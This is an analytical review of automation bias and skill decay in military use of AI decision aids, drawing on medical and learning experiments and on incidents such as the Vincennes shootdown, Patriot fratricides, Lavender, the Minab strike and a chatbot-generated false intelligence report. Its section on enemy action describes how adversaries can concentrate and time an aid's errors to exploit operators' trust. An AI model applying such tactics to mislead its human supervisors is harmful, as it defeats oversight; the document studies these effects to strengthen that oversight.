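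Even if the AI was responsible, "skill decay" may be the wrong term for the decline. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and still did 47 per cent of their procedures in the later period without AI, so it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on.

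A commander needs to know whether analysts have lost the skill or only the habit of looking carefully. If they have lost the skill, they need retraining before the unit can work without its software. If they have lost only the habit, the worst period may be the first hours or days after the software fails, and they may recover by themselves. A fall in performance in Poland on days without AI and no clear change in Norway months later would fit a lost habit, but neither study measured attention.

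In a review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) rates the Polish finding as a signal, meaning that it suggests a hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. That seems about right. Together, the three colonoscopy studies make a large and lasting loss of skill unlikely among experienced doctors, at least after a few months of using AI.

### People who learn with AI from the start

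Experienced doctors have decades of unaided practice, which a recruit joining a unit in 2026 will not have. The Norwegian study included seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found polyps in 31.9 per cent of procedures before they had the AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after it was removed.

The last figure is weak evidence of a lasting benefit, because two doctors who had improved did just over half of the procedures in the final phase, and some of the others did fewer than 20. If each doctor counts equally, the average fell from 31.8 to 30.1 per cent. Pedersen and colleagues' adjusted estimate also shows practically no change, with an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). The doctors gained well over a year of experience between the first and last phases, so they might have been expected to improve anyway. The study had no group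 of trainees who never used AI, so it can't show whether the AI held them back.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. In the first 1,000 procedures each doctor did alone, with no AI, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, against 30.3 per cent for the others. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts taught the AI-trained doctors to examine the bowel more thoroughly. Those doctors did seem to take about a minute longer, although 38 per cent of the times were missing.

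This is the clearest evidence that people can learn from an aid, but it comes from only six doctors. The 6,000 patients make the detection rates precise. However, the doctors weren't randomly assigned to their training, so the difference may be due to the AI or to one or two doctors in the first group who were more careful. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of larger randomised trials with trainees, notes that every trial measured detection with the AI on and none tested the trainees afterwards without it.

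### Randomised experiments on learning

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a stricter test in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a library that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored about four points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 per cent difference. That group was also not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant.

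The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. This result is worrying for human supervision of AI, which depends on people finding errors. An analyst who has never had to work out why a detection was false may not be able to recognize false detections.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers into six patterns:

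| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
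| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The programmers who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything, but they scored far higher on the quiz. However, each row contains only a few people, and they chose how to work. The more curious or capable ones may have asked for explanations and would have done well anyway.

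An experiment can get around this problem by giving people different versions of the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial in which Bastani and colleagues did this with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than a control group with no AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127 per cent better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than the control group's. The hints may have prevented the harm, but they did not improve exam results.

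Other trials that Fan reviews found effects in both directions. Barcaui tested 120 students 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than the rest. Contractor and Reyes ran a supervised test with 211 people and found that access to an AI assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain remaining a week later. In that study too, people who had asked the AI to explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write text for them did not. The results may depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. Fan considers this a strong candidate explanation but not an established finding, because no trial has yet assigned it at random; researchers can choose which version of the AI people get, but not how they use it.

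The effect can appear within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 1,222 people solved problems for about ten minutes, with or without a chatbot. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The first experiment may have exaggerated the difference because of how it excluded weak participants. The second corrected this, and people who had used the chatbot solved 71 per cent of the final fraction problems, compared with 77 per cent for the others. In the third, which tested reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent.

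In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61 per cent of chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. They also skipped more problems than the control group.

Participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in ten minutes. The control group had just practiced on 11 problems, while people who copied the answers had missed that practice. Some of the others who had help may have lost patience when it was removed. Participants also received the same pay whether they were right or wrong, so they had little reason to persist. An intelligence analyst whose colleagues depend on the answer would probably try harder. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

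### Would anyone notice?

Performing well with an aid is poor evidence of skill without it. Fan describes data from 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT was released, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores rose in unsupervised tests but fell in supervised ones.

Whether people notice their own skill loss is less clear. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that someone who has stopped doing a task knows they are out of practice, while a surgeon who operates successfully with AI every week has no such warning. This is plausible, but they offer it as a question for research. In the programming experiment, people who had used the AI rated their own learning lower than those who had not, which is some evidence that people are at least partly aware of the effect. However, they had just spent half an hour on an unfamiliar task,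 and an analyst whose skill slips a little each month has no comparable moment to reflect on it.

The Polish clinics could detect a decline in doctors' skill because the doctors worked without AI on some days and the clinics had laboratory results for the tissue they removed. A targeting staff that always uses its software will have no unaided work to assess and no comparable results to check it against, unless someone schedules tests without the software.

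### Refresher practice

The obvious remedy is to have people occasionally work without the aid. According to Macnamara and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots periodically use their manual skills on most flights, after a rise in near misses and other signs that these skills were declining. The recommendation does not show whether the practice worked or how much of it pilots need.

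The airline study suggests that the content of practice matters as much as the amount. If the pilots' manual steering had declined less than their navigation, then steering by hand while the computer plans the route would exercise the wrong skill. Likewise, it would be a mistake to count an analyst's manual approval of boxes as targeting practice. A useful refresher would have analysts start from a raw image with no boxes, or have staff rank targets and choose weapons without the software's suggestions.

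Fan cites learning research that supports making such sessions hard. People often remember more when practice forces them to recall things and correct their own errors, even though such practice feels less successful at the time. If an instructor quickly supplies the answer, trainees could enjoy the session but learn little.

The colonoscopy studies offer some evidence on how often doctors need to practice without AI, although they were not designed to test this. In Japan, detection stayed stable or improved for three years while doctors regularly worked unaided. In Poland, detection fell even though almost half of the later procedures were unaided. If the AI caused that fall, frequent practice alone did not prevent it, and one unaided day a month would be unlikely to do better. Doctors might have to approach those days differently, for example by knowing that someone will check what they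 missed.

An aid could also provide some of the practice itself. Fan describes a trial with 968 people in which Kumar and colleagues had participants practise empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts. The participants improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. Software that showed its own boxes only after the analyst had marked an image would work similarly. This would take longer, and targeting staff use the software to save time, so it may be more realistic in quiet periods or for a small share of images.

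### Which military tasks are similar

Searching satellite or drone images is the closest match to colonoscopy. In both jobs, a person looks for something small and easy to miss while software marks likely places, and the person remains responsible for whatever the software fails to mark. But the doctor steers the camera and so stays physically involved in the search, while an image analyst may only have to look at the places the software marks. Doctors also learn from the laboratory whether they were right about a growth they removed, while an analyst often never finds out. And an enemy would use camouflage and decoys to fool the software, a problem that doctors looking for adenomas don't face.

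Battle management has more in common with flying an airliner. Staff have to remember where their own forces are, what comes next and which plans have changed, and these skills were the weakest among the airline pilots. Officers who plan with software that ranks the options may lose them in the same way. Those who have never planned without it are like the programmers, who had a working product at the end of the session but understood less about it.

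Some military work has no good counterpart in this research. A commander who approves a strike must weigh the value of the target against the likely harm to civilians, which detection rates and quizzes don't measure. The studies also tested individuals, while targeting depends on people handing work to one another. About 20 people using Maven could not do the work of the old targeting cell of 2,000 by hand, even if they all kept their unaided skills.

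## Accidents and decisions in real operations

Most of the public evidence on how operators have used decision aids in air-defence batteries and wartime headquarters comes from accident inquiries and leaks to journalists. In some cases people acted on wrong output, but in one of the deadliest the system had correct data and the crew fired anyway.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

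Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew, under extreme stress, rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner and substituted a wrong judgement of their own. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes a less clear-cut case. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and that its transponder was sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military code, which they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. By this account, Aegis supplied correct readings but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so people had to work out what it was.

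The investigators thought the crew may have read the wrong transponder code because the operator left his equipment set to the airport's position after the airliner had flown on, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground. They thought the altitude error came from stress and from what they called scenario fulfilment, in which the crew expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Some later analysts think a change in track numbers is a more likely cause of the altitude error. The airliner's track number changed when the ships' systems merged their reports, and the old number went to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

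The Vincennes crew never took in what Aegis was showing, so more trust in the system would not have helped them. The Berlin students who opened the right gauges but remembered the wrong values had a similar problem. The ship's large screens made matters worse because they did not show altitude. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into showing on them whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

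The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. So the available data were good enough for the right decision, at least for a captain who was not in a gun battle.

Another cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter in December 2024 after its crew mistook it for an anti-ship missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, Navy investigators found that the carrier strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the Navy had identified as a missile, and then a voice on the radio said to stop shooting. The battle watch captain still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

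### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that can classify and engage targets automatically while a crew supervises. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired on the radar, but nobody was hurt.

The first shootdown, on 23 March, was a commission error. A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed a missile was coming for them and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United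 States, so the crew lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where.

It is hard to say how much of this was overreliance. The crew had few ways to check the classification, and the most obvious one, the transponder, gave no sign that the aircraft was friendly. An attentive crew with the same equipment might have fired too.

After the loss of the Tornado, units began keeping their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. The second shootdown happened on 2 April, after a ballistic missile that did not exist appeared on their screens. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre in *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired, and the missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18. In this account, the officer apparently didn't realise that the system would fire without anyone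 accepting a recommendation.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It judged that Patriot had done well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes in nine engagements and a probable success in the ninth. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would react too slowly, but in 2003 many friendly aircraft were also flying. The board wanted operators to have more control. It also criticised the poor performance of the friend-or-foe equipment and the lack of a shared air picture. Operators could not have fixed either problem by being more sceptical of the software.

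John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot early in its development and returned to it after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes problems that began long before 2003. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not fully correct the fault or teach crews to watch for it. Patriot's reputation after the 1991 Gulf War encouraged more faith in the automation. Crews trained largely through routine drills, which taught them to follow procedures but gave them little practice at deciding whether the system was wrong. The Army also put inexperienced people into important crew positions and moved them on before they could become experts.

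Hawley argued that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the person has to understand both the battle and the software. The Army had treated automation as a reason to expect less of its crews. Fourteen years after the shootdowns, Hawley still considered training a weakness.

This case is the most informative about change over time, and the change Hawley describes happened mainly to the organisation. Like the recruits who learn image analysis with software from the start, a crew member who arrived in 2002 may never have been taught to do more than follow the software. That person need not have lost any skill or become complacent. Hawley's explanation is persuasive, but he reconstructed much of it afterwards. The Army did not test the same crews' unaided judgement every year, so nobody can say how fast their expertise declined or how much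 the decline contributed to either shootdown.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that estimates how likely a person in Gaza is to belong to an armed group. One of two accounts of how Israeli officers used it comes from an investigation that the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to check that the person was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the investigation as showing that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp", despite evidence that Lavender was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

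The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues give the second account in a footnote, citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They write that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, an officer who approved a doubtful target may have been following a policy on how much error was acceptable.

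The difference matters because lowering the threshold can increase the number of mistakes even if the officers' behavior stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90 out of 100, and 50 of them are not militants. A commander who needs more targets lowers the threshold to 70, which yields 5,000 people, 1,000 of whom are not militants. Officers who approve every name would let through 20 times as many errors, although they are checking as carefully as before. A researcher who saw only the errors might conclude that the officers had grown complacent.

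Both accounts could be true, because commanders could have chosen the threshold while officers below them spent only seconds on each name. In the +972 account too, the army authorised officers to rely on Lavender after staff had checked a sample of its results, and the quick checks followed. Kahn and colleagues accept that procedures may instruct operators to follow recommendations uncritically. In that case, the overreliance would come from the orders, and retraining the officers would do little to reduce it.

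Neither account establishes how long a typical approval took. The first relies on a few anonymous officers, who may have worked in different units and at different times, and Kahn and colleagues mention the second only briefly. The later experiments with Israeli personnel found no automation bias, but they can't settle the question because the participants weren't reviewing thousands of names during a war. Time-stamped approval records and the orders in force on each date would help, but Israel has not published such records.

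### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four sources. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

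According to the leaked account in Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board by the time officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

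Using AI to format the report may have done as much harm as the original mistake. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer can decide how far to trust a chatbot. When the same claim appears in a familiar format, readers will naturally judge it by the record of the analysts who normally write such reports. Later readers then find it almost impossible to calibrate their trust, because even a careful reading may give them no reason to ask whether a person had identified the cargo. CNN also found that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

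Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, since the analyst seems to have accepted the chatbot's conclusion instead of assessing the evidence, but there is no public record of what the analyst checked. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

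The public accounts also leave out what prompted officials to look again. If the military always re-examines the raw intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, a safeguard worked, although very late. If instead one sceptical officer happened to ask a question, the next false report might get through. The stakes may have helped in either case, because a possible clash with China justifies hours of checking that a routine report would not get.

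CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going. Neither the Pentagon nor the commands involved had commented when the story appeared.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a UN mission reported 157 deaths. A preliminary American inquiry indicated the United States was responsible. The likely cause was old intelligence, according to KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* and officials who spoke to The Washington Post (2026).

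Satellite images from 2013 show the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The military's target database did not reflect the change, although a separate surveillance tool had picked it up. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, says that an intelligence analyst had also written a note about the change, but the targeting staff missed it.

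The platform for developing targets also had built-in alerts about old data. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders went ahead despite warnings that the intelligence needed fresh vetting. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

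If this account is right, the strike does not fit the usual description of automation bias, because the system gave a warning and people overrode it. They may have knowingly accepted a risk to save time, or they may have seen so many alerts that a single one meant little to them. If, for example, 600 of 1,000 targets carried an alert about old data and five of those sites had really changed, fewer than one alert in a hundred would point to a changed site, and overriding one would rarely lead to a mistaken strike. A law professor quoted by Common Dreams said that many of the actual targets were based on intelligence more than a decade old.

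Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common kind of human mistake in wartime. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. They could have found the new walls by comparing old and recent satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

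These statements don't rule out overreliance. "Human error" could include a reviewer skipping the comparison because the target was already in Maven and looked complete. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. To show overreliance, investigators would need to know who reviewed that recommendation, which images they could have opened and whether they would have checked more carefully without the software. No public evidence answers these questions, so operator overreliance at Minab remains possible but unproven.

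The Pentagon's inquiry may contain some of the answers. Its author submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, but the Pentagon had still not published it in late October. Cohen's sources also said that the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, but a US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. The official also said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

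Keating reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation. This check could catch the next outdated target, but it could also persuade staff that they no longer need to check the age of the data themselves. Any outdated target that Maven missed would then be more likely to go unnoticed.

### From single cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to show that a particular failure can happen. The Tornado shootdown shows that a trained crew will not always stop a wrong classification, and the Chinese ship case shows that an AI error can reach armed forces in the field in an ordinary-looking report. Cases also suggest what to look for elsewhere, such as missing altitude displays or alerts that officers routinely override.

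These cases are much less useful for estimating how often such failures happen. The Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 2003 with about 60 Patriot units deployed, which meant possibly millions of encounters between a Patriot radar and a friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns are therefore compatible with a very low failure rate per encounter. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. At least one of the first thousand, in Minab, was a terrible mistake. Nobody has published how many of the others were wrong, or how many wrong targets the staff removed from the list in time.

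The biggest gap in the record is the errors that people catch, because journalists and investigators have little reason to write about an analyst who rejects a bad detection. Suppose one headquarters receives 1,000 wrong recommendations and catches 950, while another receives 100 and catches 50. Each lets through 50 errors, so their accident records look the same, even though the first catches 95 per cent and the second only half.

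Successful corrections that become public tend to be spectacular. Keating mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false. His decision became widely known only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Chinese ship incident became public within months, but only because people talked to CNN, and they might not have done so if a colleague had corrected the analyst before the report went out.

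Investigators also work backwards from the disaster, which makes earlier warnings look more significant than they may have seemed at the time. We could better judge whether overriding an alert at Minab was reckless if we knew how often officers had overridden the same alert without consequences, and how often the site had really changed. An inquiry into a single strike has little reason to collect those figures.

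A rise in accidents would not show that operators were getting worse, either. Maven has gained users so quickly that the total would rise even if each person made no more errors than before. Reporters who had covered Minab would probably also look harder for accidents.

Comparing many strikes over time avoids some of these problems. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, and no evidence that AI had reduced it. This finding is a useful check on claims that AI makes strikes more precise. But civilian harm also depends on where forces strike, with what weapons and under what rules, so a rise in harm is weak evidence of whether operators had become less careful.

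Armed forces already have some of the missing evidence in the Maven detections that their analysts rejected. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, but a military could check them against later imagery of the same sites to find out how often its analysts were right.

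## How enemy action and combat conditions change reliance

Later imagery could show how often a unit's analysts were right last month, but that record is a poorer guide to next month if the enemy changes tactics. Combat differs in four ways from the clinics, motorways and classrooms where much of the research was done. An aid that has worked for months can become unreliable within hours. The enemy can partly choose which cases the aid gets wrong. Operators may learn late, or never, whether a decision was right. The aid may also stop working just when they need it most. Researchers have studied these conditions one or two at a time, often with civilians and mostly over short periods.

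### After 200 good recommendations

The trust model can illustrate how experience affects the response to a sudden change. As before, a correct recommendation adds 1 to *a* and an error adds 3 to *b*. After 200 correct recommendations in a row, the invented analyst has *a* = 204 and *b* = 2, so trust, *a* / (*a* + *b*), is 0.99.

Suppose the enemy then starts jamming a sensor, and the aid's accuracy drops to 60 per cent. Of the next 50 recommendations, about 30 will be correct and 20 wrong. If the analyst learns every outcome, *a* rises to 234 and *b* to 62, and trust falls to about 0.79. If the analyst learns none of the outcomes, neither total changes and trust stays at 0.99.

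| Outcomes the analyst learns about | Trust after 50 decisions, experienced analyst (starts at 0.99) | Trust after 50 decisions, new analyst (starts at 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| One in five | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| None | 0.99 | 0.67 |

At the Army's hoped-for pace of 72 seconds per decision, these 50 decisions would take one hour. The new analyst adapts much faster because he or she has less good experience to outweigh.

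The weights are invented, and with full feedback the model probably makes people look slower than they are. It treats 20 errors in an hour the same as 20 errors spread over a year, whereas a real analyst who saw five errors in a row would probably stop and ask what had changed. The bottom row doesn't depend on the weights, because even a very alert person can't react without some sign of trouble.

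### Errors that an enemy chooses

An enemy can concentrate an aid's errors on the most important targets by disguising them. Bad weather can also make an aid less reliable, but not on those targets in particular. Suppose an area contains 1,000 objects, including 50 missile launchers, and a detector misjudges 50 objects. If the errors fall at random, it will get two or three launchers wrong. If the enemy has put most of its effort into disguising launchers, it might get 30 wrong. The detector is still right 95 per cent of the time overall, but only 40 per cent of the time on launchers. An analyst who goes by the overall record will trust it far too much on launchers.

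Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* that the timing of errors can also matter. People are more likely to accept an error once the aid has been right for a while. If errors are frequent or obvious, people stop relying on the aid, and its later errors no longer influence them. In a computer simulation, more frequent interference was therefore not always more effective. But the people in it were simulated too, so the result partly reflects the researchers' assumptions about trust.

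Few studies have tested those assumptions with real people. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI, published from 2021 to 2025, and judged that only nine dealt meaningfully with human factors. They used keywords and a measure of text similarity to narrow the list before reading, so they may have missed some.

### Do officers notice a cyberattack?

*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, treats suspicion as separate from trust. It defines suspicion as a state in which a person is uncertain, is actively thinking about possible explanations, and thinks somebody may mean harm. Suspicion differs from distrust because a suspicious analyst has not yet decided whether to trust the aid.

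In the most relevant military experiment, *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), 32 Air Force officers operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle in eight scenarios. A separate program, called a sentinel, was supposed to warn them of cyberattacks. In some scenarios it gave no warning of an attack, and in others it gave a false warning.

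When the sentinel missed an attack, the officers still became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond, but Gay and colleagues classed 21.9 per cent of the responses as overreliance and another 17.2 per cent as less desirable. After false alarms, 95.3 per cent of responses were highly desirable. These percentages are rough estimates because they correspond to only 14, 11 and 61 responses out of 64, the total that each kind of scenario would produce if every officer faced it twice.

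More suspicious officers tended to respond more slowly and less well, but suspicion may not have been the cause. An attack without a warning would make officers suspicious and also make the right response harder to find.

A warning alone did not make the officers more suspicious. In an earlier dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay concludes that warnings instead prompt people to search more widely, which may then lead to suspicion. This is roughly what a designer would want, and it suggests an occasional false alarm does little harm. But eight scenarios can't show whether officers would still search after three months of daily false alarms.

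### Too busy to be suspicious

Calhoun and colleagues tested how workload affects suspicion in 261 psychology students. Each student chose routes through a city for a military convoy, first on two practice trips and then on six that counted. On each trip, an automated aid recommended one of three routes. The researchers warned all the students that enemy agents might have hacked the aid.

The aid always recommended the best route to some students and the worst route to others, while a third group received a mixture. Students who received only bad advice were the most suspicious and those who received only good advice were the least, although the researchers had expected the mixture to cause the most suspicion because it was the least predictable. An enemy who corrupted a few recommendations might therefore arouse less suspicion than one who corrupted them all, even among people who had been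 told to expect interference. The students learned after every trip how good their route had been, which made bad advice much easier to spot than it would be in combat.

Some students had only 15 seconds to choose, some had to work out fuel use by hand, and some had to do both. Suspicion generally fell as these demands increased. The students thought less about what might be going on, but their uncertainty did not reliably fall. They may have had doubts but no time to pursue them. Fan and colleagues cite research in which people under tight deadlines tended to follow the AI, while those with more time were better able to verify its suggestions.

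These effects were small. Advice quality accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in suspicion, and workload for about 3 per cent. Suspicion was measured by questionnaire, and the Army aviators' questionnaire answers did not predict how much they used their automation.

Suspicion may not last, either. Preliminary findings from another experiment in the same report, with 370 people, indicated that suspicion rose, levelled off and then declined. The researcher had expected this because staying suspicious takes mental effort. If the same happens over a campaign, a first-day warning about enemy interference might not keep staff alert for long.

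### Lack of sleep

Tired people may rely more on an aid, especially if their own judgement is getting worse. UT Austin's *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split Second Decision Making, Study Shows* (2009) reports an experiment in which 49 West Point cadets did a sorting task twice, 24 hours apart. The 21 cadets who went without sleep in between got worse at quick judgements that combine several pieces of information at once. One of the researchers said soldiers depend on such judgements when they have a split second to tell an enemy from a civilian.

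Tiredness may also make it harder to notice that an aid has changed. *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, by Ferguson, describes a laboratory experiment at Washington State University on how well people adapt to the unexpected. Hans Van Dongen, one of the researchers, told Respiratory Therapy that sleep-deprived people can't process feedback from their actions and from changing circumstances. That is a sweeping conclusion to draw from a laboratory task, but if it is even partly right, a sleep-deprived analyst who receives full feedback might respond more like one who receives none.

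Yet tired people don't always check an aid's advice less. In another experiment with the Berlin life-support simulation, 32 engineering students used a diagnostic aid both during the day and at night, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session, which took place during the day for 16 students and at night for the other 16. Seven of the daytime group followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the night group. Students also opened more of the necessary readings at night, 97 per cent against 92 per cent. They seem to have known that they were tired and taken more care.

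The extra care slowed the students on a secondary task during the night. Their workload was fairly light, so they had time for it. An officer short of both sleep and time might not be able to check more carefully, but no experiment described here combined a sleepless night with a 15-second limit.

### When the aid disappears

The students in that experiment also had to work without the aid for the last 40 minutes of each session. The more automated version, which could carry out the repair as well as name the fault, had helped tired students most, and those using it worked as fast at night as by day. Without it, they took considerably longer to diagnose faults at night than by day. Students who had used the less automated version did not have this extra difficulty at night.

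An enemy has every reason to jam a network at the start of an attack, whereas outages in civilian work are often unrelated to how busy people are. If a targeting aid is available for 98 per cent of the year, it is unavailable for about 175 hours, or just over a week. Staff can plan around those hours if maintenance causes the outages, but outages caused by the enemy may all come during an offensive, when staff have the most decisions to make and the least sleep. They would also reveal any skill decay that had gone unnoticed while the aid was working.

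### Blaming the wrong adviser

A staff that learns of a bad result still has to work out what caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval game in which each side had an aircraft carrier. The US Navy's research office funded the work, but the 26 people in the analysis were civilian video-game players.

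Each player had five aircraft and decided once a minute how many to send to defend their own carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser advised on defence and another on attack. Players had 30 seconds for each decision, and a game lasted up to seven minutes. They played six games that counted and saw a final score after each one.

Scores depended mainly on when players sent their defenders, and less on when they attacked. The best results came from sending defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy appeared. After a bad game, a player would therefore have gained most by overruling the defence adviser. Many instead kept the same defence and attacked later, against the attack adviser's advice. Players who had attacked early were significantly more likely to change their timing after a bad game than players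 who had attacked late.

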